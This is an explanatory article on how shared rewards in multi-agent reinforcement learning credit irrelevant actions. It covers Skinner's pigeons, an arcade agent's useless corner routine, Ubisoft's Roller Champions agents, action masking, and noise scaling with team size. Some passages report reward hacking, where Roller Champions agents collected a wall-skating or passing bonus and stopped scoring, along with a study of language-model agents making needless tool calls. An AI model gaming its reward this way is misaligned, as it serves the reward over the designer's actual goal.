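# Superstition in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how shared rewards credit the wrong actions, and what reduces it

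## What superstition means for animals and learning agents

In machine learning, a superstition is a behaviour that an agent learns because reward followed it, even though the behaviour does not cause the reward. The term comes from psychology. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons on a timer, watched them develop rituals between meals, and compared the rituals to a card player's habits for changing his luck. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can produce similar behaviour. Teams of programs that share one reward have another way of developing superstitions, and developers at the game company Ubisoft applied Skinner's term to such a team in 2020.

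### How an agent learns from reward

In a simple football game, two programs might play on the same team, one as striker and one as keeper. Each program is an agent, which means that several times a second it receives the positions of the ball and the players and picks an action, such as running, passing, shooting or jumping. The rule it uses to pick is its policy, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, so the keeper might stand still 90% of the time and jump 10% of the time. One match is an episode. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events, here 1 when the team scores and 0 when the match ends without a goal. It is a shared reward because both agents receive the same number, whichever of them scored.

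At first the policies are close to random. The training program runs a batch of matches, say fifty, and then adjusts both networks a little. The hard part is credit assignment, working out which actions, by which agents, caused the goals.

Policy-gradient methods assign credit crudely, making an action more likely when better-than-expected reward follows it and less likely when worse follows. The number used for the expected reward is called the baseline. If a team scores in 30% of its matches and the training program uses a constant baseline of 0.3, every action before a goal gets a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and every action in a goalless match gets −0.3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that subtracting a baseline changes only how widely the updates scatter around their average direction, not the direction itself, and warns against reading the baseline as a penalty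 on the agent. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the baseline can be any function of the situation that does not depend on the action.

For one match, the update to an agent's policy is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy network π, and η is the step size. G is the total reward after moment t, and b is the baseline for the situation s at that moment. The last factor is the direction in which to move θ to make the action a that the agent took more probable. The training program goes back through the match and makes each action more probable in proportion to how far the reward after it exceeded expectations, or less probable if the reward fell short. With a batch, it averages this update over all the matches.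 Williams published the method, called REINFORCE, in 1992. The version above follows Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but without the discount that shrinks rewards further in the future.

The bracket in the formula is a rough estimate, from one match, of the advantage. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. Suppose a shot from a certain spot brings a goal half the time, while the policy's average from there is 0.3. The shot's advantage is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A single match gives an estimate of 0.7 if the shot scores and −0.3 if it misses, and these estimates average 0.2 over many matches.

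Suppose the keeper jumps on the spot while the striker attacks at the other end. If the jump has no effect on the attack, its advantage is zero. But in a match that the striker wins, the jump gets 0.7, like everything else that came before the goal, because the formula uses only the order of events and has no term for whether an action caused the reward.

Many methods also train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward from the current situation. Its prediction can serve as the baseline, perhaps 0.3 at kick-off and 0.8 when the striker faces an open goal. It can also stand in for rewards that have not yet arrived, so the policy can learn before the match ends. These methods are called "actor-critic" because the policy is the actor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, credits Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000) among their originators.

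### Skinner's pigeons and their critics

Skinner thought animals learn in much this way, from the order of events alone. For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

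Skinner attributed these habits to accidental reinforcement. A bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the hopper appeared, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when the next meal comes. Repetitions that bring no food weaken the habit, so the meals have to come close together. Intervals of 15 seconds worked very well, and intervals of a minute worked much less well. Once formed, a habit could persist long after the food stopped. One bird that hopped from side to side made more than 10,000 hops after Skinner stopped the food before it more or less quit. When he restarted the food, the hopping returned. He extinguished it a second time and restarted the food again, and the bird began walking around the cage instead. Skinner noted that "the food would appear as often if the pigeon did nothing" or if it did something else.

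Steele (2019), in the encyclopedia entry *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner's report left out how many sessions the birds had and how closely each response coincided with food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recorded these kinds of details in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They gave four pigeons food regardless of behaviour, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in others, while an observer pressed buttons to log what each bird was doing and when.

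The birds showed two kinds of behaviour. Just after a meal they circled, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor, and these "interim" activities differed from bird to bird. Later in the interval each bird settled into a "terminal" response that lasted until the food came. In all four birds this response eventually became pecking, nearly always at the wall around the food opening. The way the pecking developed counts against Skinner's account. In the first sessions three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, and this behaviour coincided with food most often. Accidental reinforcement should have maintained it, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. In Bird 49 the switch came between the seventh and eighth sessions. Staddon, replying in 2020 to a review of his book *The New Behaviorism*, pointed out that this bird's pecking had never coincided with food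 before the switch, and he said flatly that Skinner's conclusion was wrong. He and Simmelhag had been more guarded in 1971, conceding that one bird fitted their account only partly and that other laboratories had seen rituals other than pecking persist for considerable periods.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments and partly disagreed with all the earlier explanations. Their birds hardly pecked. Most circled away after eating, then came back and stepped, bobbed and bumped along the wall that held the hopper, and this behaviour was very similar from bird to bird. Two of the experiments directly tested accidental reinforcement. In one, the experimenters first trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, so that these acts would often coincide with food once it was delivered on a timer. Both habits faded quickly and the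 usual wall behaviour replaced them. In the other, birds lost their food if they stayed near the hopper. All four still developed the wall behaviour, although in three of them it later gave way to something else. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the "rituals" were pieces of the pigeon's ordinary food-seeking behaviour, which frequent meals triggered. They thought reward could adjust the details but was not the main cause.

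Skinner stood by his observations. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the pigeon soon shows "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography" (topography is the form of the movement). Later experimenters did not find this unpredictability. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) reviewed the literature in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* and judged the evidence for accidental reinforcement scant. Pigeons that have learned to peck a key for food generally peck less, often hardly at all, once the food arrives on a timer, even though some pecks must still come just before a meal. People are not reliably superstitious in the laboratory either. When Ono gave 20 students levers that did nothing, three developed consistent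 superstitious habits.

In *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023) tested more directly whether pigeons can tell what they have caused. They trained six pigeons to peck one key if they had caused an event and another if it had happened by itself. The birds were fairly accurate when the event was a light going out, but close to chance when it was food. Even with food, they showed no general tendency to peck the key that meant they had caused the event. Such a tendency would be expected if pigeons habitually mistook coincidence for control.

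Skinner's explanation therefore holds up poorly for pigeons, but that matters less for learning agents. The strongest evidence against it concerns the evolved food-seeking movements that pigeons bring into the cage, and a newly initialised network has none. Policy-gradient updates also strengthen, by construction, whatever came before the reward, as Skinner thought the food hopper did in his pigeons. Evidence on whether this produces lasting rituals in agents has to come from studying the agents themselves.

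### An agent that waited in the corner

The clearest published case comes from Invest, a small arcade game. It is one of four games on which Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested learning agents in *"Superstition" in the Network*, all with rewards that lead a player away from the best strategy. In Invest, the player collects a few coins and can then invest them by walking onto any of three bankers. The banker takes the points, vanishes, and pays back more after a delay. The Green Banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock, Red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and Blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible, but each investment looks like a loss at first because the gain comes much later.

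Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting points with A2C, a widely used actor-critic method, for five million frames each. All five learned nearly the same odd routine. The agent gathered the coins, paid the Green Banker, ran to a far corner on the right side of the board and waited there. When the banker came back, the agent returned, invested again and ran back to its corner. Each agent always used the same corner, either the top or the bottom one.

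The corner has no effect on the payout. Going there wastes time, since an agent that waited beside the banker's spot could reinvest immediately.

Bontrager and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. The first is that the agent learned the routine by accident. Early in training, it wandered off after investing and happened to be in the corner when the points arrived, so training credited the whole sequence. The agent kept investing because it would have lost the later points if it stopped, but it had little reason to stop going to the corner. The second explanation is that the agent could use its position as a clock, because walking across the board takes about as long as the Green Banker's delay. An agent that has invested and then reached the far wall is about to receive points. The training curve fits this explanation. Untrained agents ran into all three bankers by chance and scored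 fairly well. They then learned that investing lost them points and gave up first Blue, then Red, then Green, and their score fell. It recovered only when they returned to Green, the banker whose delay was short enough to match a walk across the board.

The training set-up makes the timing explanation more plausible. The agents trained on stretches of five steps at a time, so a payout 30 ticks after the investment lay well outside any one stretch. Credit could reach the act of investing only through the critic's predictions, and a critic can predict a payout more easily if something on the screen, such as the player's position, changes as the payout approaches. This is an inference from the settings. Nobody tested it by, say, putting a countdown on the screen. It would explain why all five agents chose the far side, when pure chance should have scattered them more widely, even though chance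 seems to have decided between top and bottom.

The routine was wasteful, but the A2C agents still averaged 69.6 points over about 150 plays. Of six planning programs, which search ahead through possible moves instead of learning from past games, only Return42 did better, with 190.12. The next best, aStar, scored 17.53, YBCriber scored 10.91, and the other three stayed below 5. Bontrager and colleagues say the comparison is loose, because the planners could query an exact simulation of the game but had only 40 milliseconds per move and no training. Still, a respectable score can hide a superstition, and people noticed this one only by watching videos of the play.

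### Testing for superstition

Watching videos works when the odd behaviour is as obvious as a sprint across the board. A more general test is to replace the suspect behaviour in the trained policy with something else, hold all else fixed, and see whether expected reward, the average over many episodes, changes. If reward drops, the behaviour was helping to earn it. If reward stays the same or rises, and training had rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour is a superstition. Skinner's remark about the pigeon that did something else is a rudimentary version of the same test. In Invest, the rules of the game are enough to show that running to the corner is a superstition. If the agent stood next to the banker's spot instead, the 5 points would still arrive after 30 ticks, and it wouldn't have to walk back before the next investment.

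The replacement action has to be innocuous, because swapping the keeper's jump for an own goal would lower the team's reward even if the jump had no effect. In a team, "all else fixed" means that the teammates keep their policies, so they can still react to the change. If the striker has learned to treat the keeper's jump as a signal to attack, the team would score fewer goals without it, and the jump would have become a real cause of goals, however it began.

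Success rates cannot replace this test. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents, which are programs built on a text-generating model that can call tools such as a search engine. Such an agent can run a search it does not need, ignore the result, answer correctly and still receive its reward. The paper's own test gives the agent the same question with and without an irrelevant cue and compares how often it picks the tool. Because this test changes the trigger rather than the search, it can show that the cue makes the agent search more often, but finding out whether the search contributes to the answer requires removing the search.

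The same test separates superstition from reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by a route that the designer did not intend. In *Roller Champions*, a roller-skating ball game, the developers wanted to encourage skating on the arena walls, so they gave the ball carrier a small reward that grew with height on the wall, to a maximum of 0.003. According to *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), the agents maximised this reward and stopped playing the game. Without the wall skating, they would not have received it, so the behaviour did cause the reward, and the fault lay in what the designers chose to reward. In a superstition, the reward can be exactly what the designer wanted, but the agent credits the wrong action for it.

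### Delay, and other players

Invest has one agent, and every point it gains results from something it did. Its payment to the Green Banker produced the profit, but the agent had to pick out that payment from the many actions it took before the profit arrived. This was difficult only because the payout was delayed.

A shared reward adds a second source of error, which remains even when there is no delay. When the striker scores, the keeper receives the same reward at the same instant, and the update credits whatever the keeper was doing, even if none of the keeper's actions caused the reward. This makes the keeper more like Skinner's pigeon than like the agent in Invest, because its reward comes from outside, at times set by someone else's behaviour. The resemblance is only partial, since some of the keeper's actions do affect the result, and the training program has to distinguish them from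 the ones that don't. Shared penalties work the same way and can teach a team member to do very little, which is known as the "lazy agent" problem.

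## How the problem appeared in training players for Roller Champions

In 2020 Nancy Iskander and three colleagues described how they had trained computer players for *Roller Champions*, which Ubisoft was then preparing for release. They needed the players to replace people who lost their connection during a match and to serve as opponents in a practice mode. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* is mostly about training players fast enough to keep up with changes to the game's rules, and it mentions superstition in only three sentences. There it cites Bontrager and colleagues, whose agent played alone and received a delayed reward, and applies the term to teams that share a reward.

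### The game and the training program

In *Roller Champions*, two teams of three skate around an oval arena and fight over one ball. A team must carry the ball through four checkpoints in order before it can shoot, and it loses that progress if the opponents take the ball. A goal is worth one point after one lap, or three or five points if the team risks a second or third lap before shooting.

For each player, a neural network receives 78 numbers about the game, including the positions and speeds of the ball and the other players. It then chooses one of nine actions: accelerate, pump, brake, throw, pass, call for a pass, dash, dodge or jump. It also chooses one of 11 directions: clockwise, anti-clockwise, up the inner wall, up the outer wall, or toward either of two teammates, any of three opponents, the ball or the goal. This makes 99 possible combinations. The developers first used ordinary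 two-dimensional coordinates for the directions, but the agents took impractically long to learn the game.

The developers trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agents learned by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. Between 3 and 15 games ran at once, without graphics and faster than real time, and ten million training steps took about ten hours. After 12 million steps the players still tended to bunch together. After 20 million they used the whole arena and completed laps more often, and coordinated play appeared at around 30 million.

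Each episode ended with the first goal instead of lasting a whole match, so it took about 30 seconds early in training and about 15 once the agents could score. Short episodes should also limit false credit, although the developers do not give this as their reason. With one goal per episode, a pointless jump can be credited for at most that goal, rather than for every goal that follows it in a full match.

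### One goal, six rewards

The reward for passing a checkpoint is 0.05 times the checkpoint's index, and the reward for a goal is 2 for each point scored. Every member of the team receives the full reward, because the developers wanted to encourage teamwork. At the same time, every member of the other team receives a penalty equal to the reward times an adjustable multiplier.

Suppose Orange attacks, Blue defends and the multiplier is 0.5. The attack follows a pattern the trained agents often used. Orange A carries the ball through two checkpoints and passes to Orange B, who is waiting at the third. B finishes the lap and scores one point. Orange C spends the attack jumping on the far side of the arena. In the table, "scaled by index" is interpreted as 0.05 times 1, 2, 3 and 4.

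| Event | Who did it | Each Orange agent receives | Each Blue agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | A | 0.05 | −0.025 |
| Checkpoint 2 | A | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Checkpoint 3 | B | 0.15 | −0.075 |
| Checkpoint 4 | B | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Goal | B | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | | 2.50 | −1.25 |

C ends up with the same 2.50 as A and B. The update also gives all three players' actions the same weight at any given moment. When A passes the ball, rewards worth 2.35 are still to come (ignoring the discount on later rewards). If the baseline for Orange is 1.50 at that point, the pass gets a weight of 2.35 − 1.50 = 0.85, and so does a jump by C at the same moment.

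Blue's players share the blame in the same way. At the moment of the pass, each has a future reward of −1.175. Subtracting the baseline of −0.75 gives each of their actions a credit of −0.425. One Blue defender may have lunged for the pass and narrowly missed, while another was facing the wrong way. The same rule makes both actions less likely, even if lunging was the best thing a defender could have done.

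The developers could not just drop the penalties, because the multiplier affected how the teams played. With a multiplier of 1, one team's loss equalled the other's gain, and the players were cautious and never attempted goals worth more than one point. With half penalties, they often attempted multi-point goals and defended well. With no penalties, they learned multi-point goals very quickly but took longer to learn to defend.

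They also tried rewarding particular behaviours, but this led to reward hacking rather than superstition. With a bonus for passing, as with the one for wall skating, the agents quickly unlearned scoring and collected the bonus instead. Earning the full wall bonus seventeen times was worth slightly more than reaching the first checkpoint, and scoring would have stopped the bonuses because a goal ended the episode. When only checkpoints and goals were rewarded, the agents still learned to pass to well-placed teammates and to skate up the walls to avoid opponents.

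### What the developers report about superstition

The developers reason that agents are susceptible to superstition because they can receive rewards and penalties for other players' actions. They then write, "Batch size is increased to prevent superstition," but don't give the size before or after the increase. They also don't say which batch they mean. PPO collects a large body of experience for each round of updates and often splits it into smaller portions, and "batch size" can refer to either. The developers don't describe any superstitious habits, measure superstition, or compare training runs with different batch sizes, so they don't show whether the increase worked. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) did vary the batch size in other team games, but it measured final performance and learning speed, not superstition.

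They are more emphatic about action masking, which removes impossible actions from an agent's choices. They call it "imperative to overcoming superstition" and to successful training. Before they added it, training was unstable, and with penalties it ended in a policy that took no actions. Superstition may have caused this, but shared penalties can also make any action look worse than doing nothing, and the developers do not explain how they told the two apart. With masking, even teams with full penalties kept playing, though cautiously. This compares results from before and after they added masking, while much else in the project was also changing, and they published no run with only the mask removed.

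Odd behaviour would not have proved superstition either. In earlier models, all three members of a team skated together for the whole match, which could easily be mistaken for a meaningless habit. The developers suspected that the players did this because the game gave bonus speed to anyone skating in another player's wake. They weakened the bonus, and in later models the players spread out. Another agent guarded the goal with repeated high jumps. A high jump near an open goal may stop a shot, even though it looks like the keeper's useless jumping in the football example.

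### How action masking works

At each decision, the *Roller Champions* program checks what the player can do. For instance, a player without the ball cannot throw it, and some moves need time to recharge. The developers also masked directions toward any target the player had no clear line of sight to.

The policy network gives every action a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Just before this step, masking replaces the score of each impossible action with a very large negative number. Since e to that power is practically zero, the agent never picks the action, and the probabilities of the other actions rise so that they still add up to 1.

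Masking also changes what the agent learns. When the agent picks action k, the update pushes the score of each action i in proportion to

$$w\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i=k]-\pi(a_i)\big)$$

Here w, the weight, is the reward that followed minus the baseline, and π(a) is the probability of action a. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if i is the action the agent picked and 0 otherwise.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. The agent picks the first action, and w is 1. Without a mask, the pushes on the four scores are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is impossible and masked, its score gets no push. The other three actions then have a probability of about 0.33 each, and the pushes on their scores are about 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33.

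Now suppose that the third action is a throw and the agent does not have the ball. Without a mask, it may still pick the throw. The throw has no effect, but a teammate scores a few seconds later, and w is 0.85. The push on the throw's score is 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, and the push on each of the other three scores is about −0.21, so the agent becomes more likely to try to throw when it does not have the ball.

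This is an especially clear case of false credit, because the match would have continued in the same way if the agent had done nothing. The throw's only drawback is that it takes up a turn the agent could have used for something else.

Huang and Ontañón prove that masking the scores does not distort learning. In any given situation, the mask either leaves a score as it is or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy is therefore an ordinary policy, and the masked update is its correct policy gradient. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which trains a program to assign jobs to factory machines, derives the same zero gradient for impossible actions. It also notes that, as a result, only possible actions lose probability after a bad result. When a *Roller Champions* team concedes a goal,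 the update would therefore reduce the probability only of actions that the players were able to take.

### How much masking helps

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in μRTS, a small strategy game built for research. Their agent had to send a worker to harvest resources and bring them back to base, earning 1 point for each harvest and 1 for each return. To give an order, it first had to select a unit by choosing its square on the map. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random choice was valid one time in 8 on a 4 × 4 map and one time in 288 on a 24 × 24 map. They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps and averaged the results over four runs. Their mask ruled out invalid choices of unit and target but still allowed some other impossible orders.

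| Map | With mask | Penalty of 0.01 per invalid action | Neither | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 30.25 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 17.37 |

Larger penalties did no better than 0.01. With a penalty of 1, the agents learned to avoid invalid choices on the smallest map but harvested nothing.

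False credit is probably not the main reason for these large differences. On the 24 × 24 map, agents with neither a mask nor a penalty selected an invalid unit in almost all of their 200 turns per game, roughly as often as random choice would. They had hardly any rewards to learn from. The 10 × 10 map is more suggestive of false credit. Agents there selected units that were not theirs about 103 times per game, far more often than chance would produce with so few such units on the board. The results do not show whether a stray reward started this useless habit or the policy simply drifted.

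To separate the two effects of masking, Huang and Ontañón also ran a version in which the agent chose only among valid units and targets, but the update used the unmasked probabilities. This version scored 40.00 on the two middle maps and 38.50 on the largest, so in this task most of the benefit came from never trying invalid choices. However, it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task on the largest map, compared with 18% for the full method, and its policy changed much more abruptly from one update to the next.

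A mask has to cover most of the impossible choices to be useful. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the whole game against other programs. Masking only the type of order, such as "attack" or "harvest", made little difference, but also masking the order's details, such as its direction and target, improved play considerably. They suggest this could explain why earlier tests in *StarCraft II*, which used partial masks, found a smaller benefit. Masking can also help outside games. In *ReFill* (2025), an agent learns to reorder large tables of numbers so that a computer can process them with less work. Without masking, the agent usually came close to the best order and then got stuck.

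*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study, gives another reason why masking helps. The researchers trained PPO agents in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Descending works only on a staircase and wastes a turn elsewhere, so training correctly makes it less likely elsewhere. But because the network uses the same internal features in many situations, descending also becomes less likely on staircases the agent has not reached yet. Without a mask, the probability of descending while on a staircase fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames, then stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%.

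Trying to descend away from a staircase is a bad choice, so blaming it is not superstition. The error is that the blame spreads too far. False credit could presumably spread in the same way, though nobody has tested this. A *Roller Champions* agent that keeps choosing to throw without the ball while its opponents score may become less willing to throw when it has the ball. Because masking can help even without superstition, an improvement from it, including the one at Ubisoft, does not show that superstition was the problem.

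Masking also changed the final scores in Craftax less than one might expect from the staircase figures. Zabounidis and colleagues tried three network designs, and masking raised their average scores from 26.9 to 30.4, 36.7 to 38.3, and 43.9 to 45.6. The unmasked agents eventually relearned to descend. Masking made almost no difference in Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game.

Agents can also come to depend on the mask. In Craftax, the masked agents' scores fell to −0.9 when they played without it, a much sharper drop than in μRTS. Zabounidis and colleagues largely solved this by also training the network to predict which actions were possible. *Roller Champions* did not have this problem, because the game can still supply the mask from its own rules when people are playing.

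### What a mask leaves in

The rules are not always easy to know in advance. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) give the example of designing a building, where it may take an extensive simulation to find out whether a single change is allowed. The usual substitute is to penalize invalid actions, which they consider a poor approach because it mixes the fixed fact that an action is invalid with rewards that vary. Their method learns from experience which actions to mask, and never has to repeat a known violation.

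Even a perfect mask removes only impossible actions. In Invest, the agent could always run to the corner, so a mask based on the rules would not have removed its superstition. In *Roller Champions*, a player far from the ball can still jump, brake or skate up a wall, and any of these actions may happen just before a teammate's goal.

A mask can also remove actions that have no effect. In *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate how much each action changes what happens next, compared with the agent's usual mix of actions. They group similar actions and mask the ones that have little effect relative to the rest of their group. Agents trained this way outperformed ordinary PPO in mazes, eight small puzzle worlds and three Atari games.

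But this method measures an action's effect on the next state of the game, while superstition concerns its effect on the reward. When Orange C jumps on the far side of the arena, the jump changes the state of the game because C leaves the ground, but it doesn't affect whether B scores. To mask the jump for that reason, the developers would already have to know which of C's actions matter to the team, which is what the agents are supposed to learn from the shared reward.

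## How a shared reward credits irrelevant actions

Even with a mask, a *Roller Champions* player such as Orange C can receive credit for a useless jump. Over enough matches, the credit for a useless action averages out to zero or less. But agents learn from a limited number of matches, in which the jump will coincide with goals slightly more or less often than it would in the long run. Adding teammates makes these chance differences larger compared with the effect of the agent's own actions.

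### Why false credit averages to zero

For one agent at one moment, the policy-gradient sample is

$$g = (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here R is the team's total reward after that moment, b is the baseline, and a is the action the agent took in situation s. The teammates' actions do not appear in the formula and affect it only through R.

Suppose that the agent's choice makes no difference in this situation, so that R has the same probabilities whichever action it picks. Suppose also that the baseline does not depend on the action. Then R − b and the action are independent, and the average of g splits into two factors:

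$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[R-b \mid s]\;\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability itself, so the second factor is

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of an agent's actions add up to 1, so one action can only become more likely if others become less likely. After a goal, the update makes whichever action the agent happened to take more likely. Over many matches, it does this for every action in proportion to how often the agent takes it, and the increases for each action cancel out the decreases from when the agent takes other actions.

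As with a single agent, the baseline does not have to be accurate for this to work. Kuba, Wen and colleagues note in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) that in a team the baseline can even depend on the other agents' actions.

If another of the agent's actions would have helped the team, the jump has a negative advantage, and the average update makes it less likely. With unlimited data, training would therefore either leave the probability of useless actions unchanged or reduce it.

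### One jump, one goal

Suppose an agent jumps half the time and otherwise stands still, and its teammate scores in half of all matches whatever the agent does. A goal is worth 1 and the baseline is 0.5, so the weight w is 0.5 after a goal and −0.5 without one. As in the masking example, the push on the jump's score is w(𝟙 − π), where 𝟙 is 1 if the agent jumped and 0 otherwise, and π, the probability of jumping, is 0.5.

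| Agent | Teammate | Probability | Push on the jump's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Scores | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Jumps | Does not score | 0.25 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 |
| Stands still | Scores | 0.25 | 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 |
| Stands still | Does not score | 0.25 | −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 |

The four pushes average zero, but each match moves the jump's score up or down by 0.25 (before multiplying by the step size). In the last row, the jump's score rises after a match in which the agent never jumped, because the update penalizes standing still for the missing goal.

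A slightly useful action, such as drawing a defender away instead of jumping, might raise the chance of a goal from 0.49 to 0.51. The average push on this action is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, a fiftieth of the push from any single match. About 51% of matches push the useful action up, compared with 50% for the useless jump.

If the policy stayed fixed for 100 matches, the pushes on the useful action would add up to 0.5 on average. But chance typically moves the total by about 2.5 in either direction, for both the useful action and the useless one. After those 100 matches, an agent could easily have more credit for jumping than for drawing defenders away.

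### When the average is not zero

The proof holds only if the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. Suppose a critic takes that action as an input and predicts a 0.6 chance of a goal when the agent jumps and 0.4 when it stands still, although the true chance is 0.5 either way. With this prediction as the baseline, the average push on the jump is −0.05, which is ten times the size of the push on the useful action. More data will not remove this push.

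The same mistake has the opposite effect if the critic's prediction replaces a reward that has not arrived yet. With a baseline of 0.5, jumping raises the jump's score by (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.05. Standing still also raises the jump's score, by (0.4 − 0.5) × −0.5 = 0.05. Every sample therefore makes the jump more likely, whether or not the teammate scores. Errors of this kind may have contributed to the trips to the corner in Invest, though nobody has measured them.

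The proof also assumes on-policy sampling, meaning the policy being updated is the one that chose the actions. Suppose the agent jumped half the time while collecting data, but an update has since raised the probability to 0.6. The average of 𝟙 − π is now 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 instead of zero. If the baseline is also too low by 0.1, the average push on the jump is −0.01, which is twice the size of the push on the useful action. Its direction doesn't depend on whether jumping helps.

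PPO, the method Ubisoft used, takes several update steps from the same batch, so only the first step is strictly on-policy. Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO compensates by multiplying each sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and that it limits this ratio. The ratio reduces the mismatch between the batch and the updated policy, but the limit makes the correction inexact.

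### How the noise grows with the team

Now give the agent n teammates instead of one. Each of them independently earns the team 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent receives the sum. The baseline is n/2. The variance of one coin flip is 1/4, so the variance of the team's reward is n/4. Since (𝟙 − π)² is always 1/4, the variance of the push on the jump is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{push}] = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{n}{4} = \frac{n}{16}$$

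The typical size of the push is the square root of this, 0.25√n. An action that adds 0.02 to the team's expected reward still has an average push of only 0.005, so the signal-to-noise ratio for one sample is 0.005 / (0.25√n) = 0.02/√n.

| Teammates | Average push on the useful action | Typical noise in one sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 1.25 | 0.004 |
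| 100 | 0.005 | 2.50 | 0.002 |

Averaging over a batch reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of samples. An agent with 100 teammates thus needs 100 times as many samples as an agent with one teammate to distinguish the useful action equally well. Dividing the team's reward by the number of agents does not help because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999) already described this problem, attributing slow learning from a global reward to the signal being "diluted" by the large number of agents. The agents in its simulations did eventually reach the best result, as one would expect if the noise averages out.

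A better algorithm cannot entirely avoid the cost if it sees only the team's reward. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved this with a game about as simple as the jump example. Each of n agents chooses once between two actions, one right and one wrong, and the team's reward is the share of agents that chose correctly. In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy takes at least

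$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

trials. The proof works by counting. The reward can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different sequences of rewards, and a fixed algorithm can end up with at most that many policies. But there are 2^n ways to decide which actions are right, and any one policy is nearly optimal for only a tiny fraction of them. With too few trials, there are not enough possible policies to cover all the games.

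Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the required number of trials grows in proportion to the number of agents. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, the formula gives a minimum of about 2,800 days. If the algorithm received each agent's own reward, had information about which agents influence one another, and explored well enough, the required number of trials would grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

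Bagnell and Ng also compared learning methods in a noisy version of the game. Their main learner for the team's reward used least squares to fit a separate effect for each agent. A gradient-based learner with the same reward did significantly worse, probably because least squares accounts for what every agent did in each trial, whereas the policy-gradient formula treats the teammates' actions as random noise.

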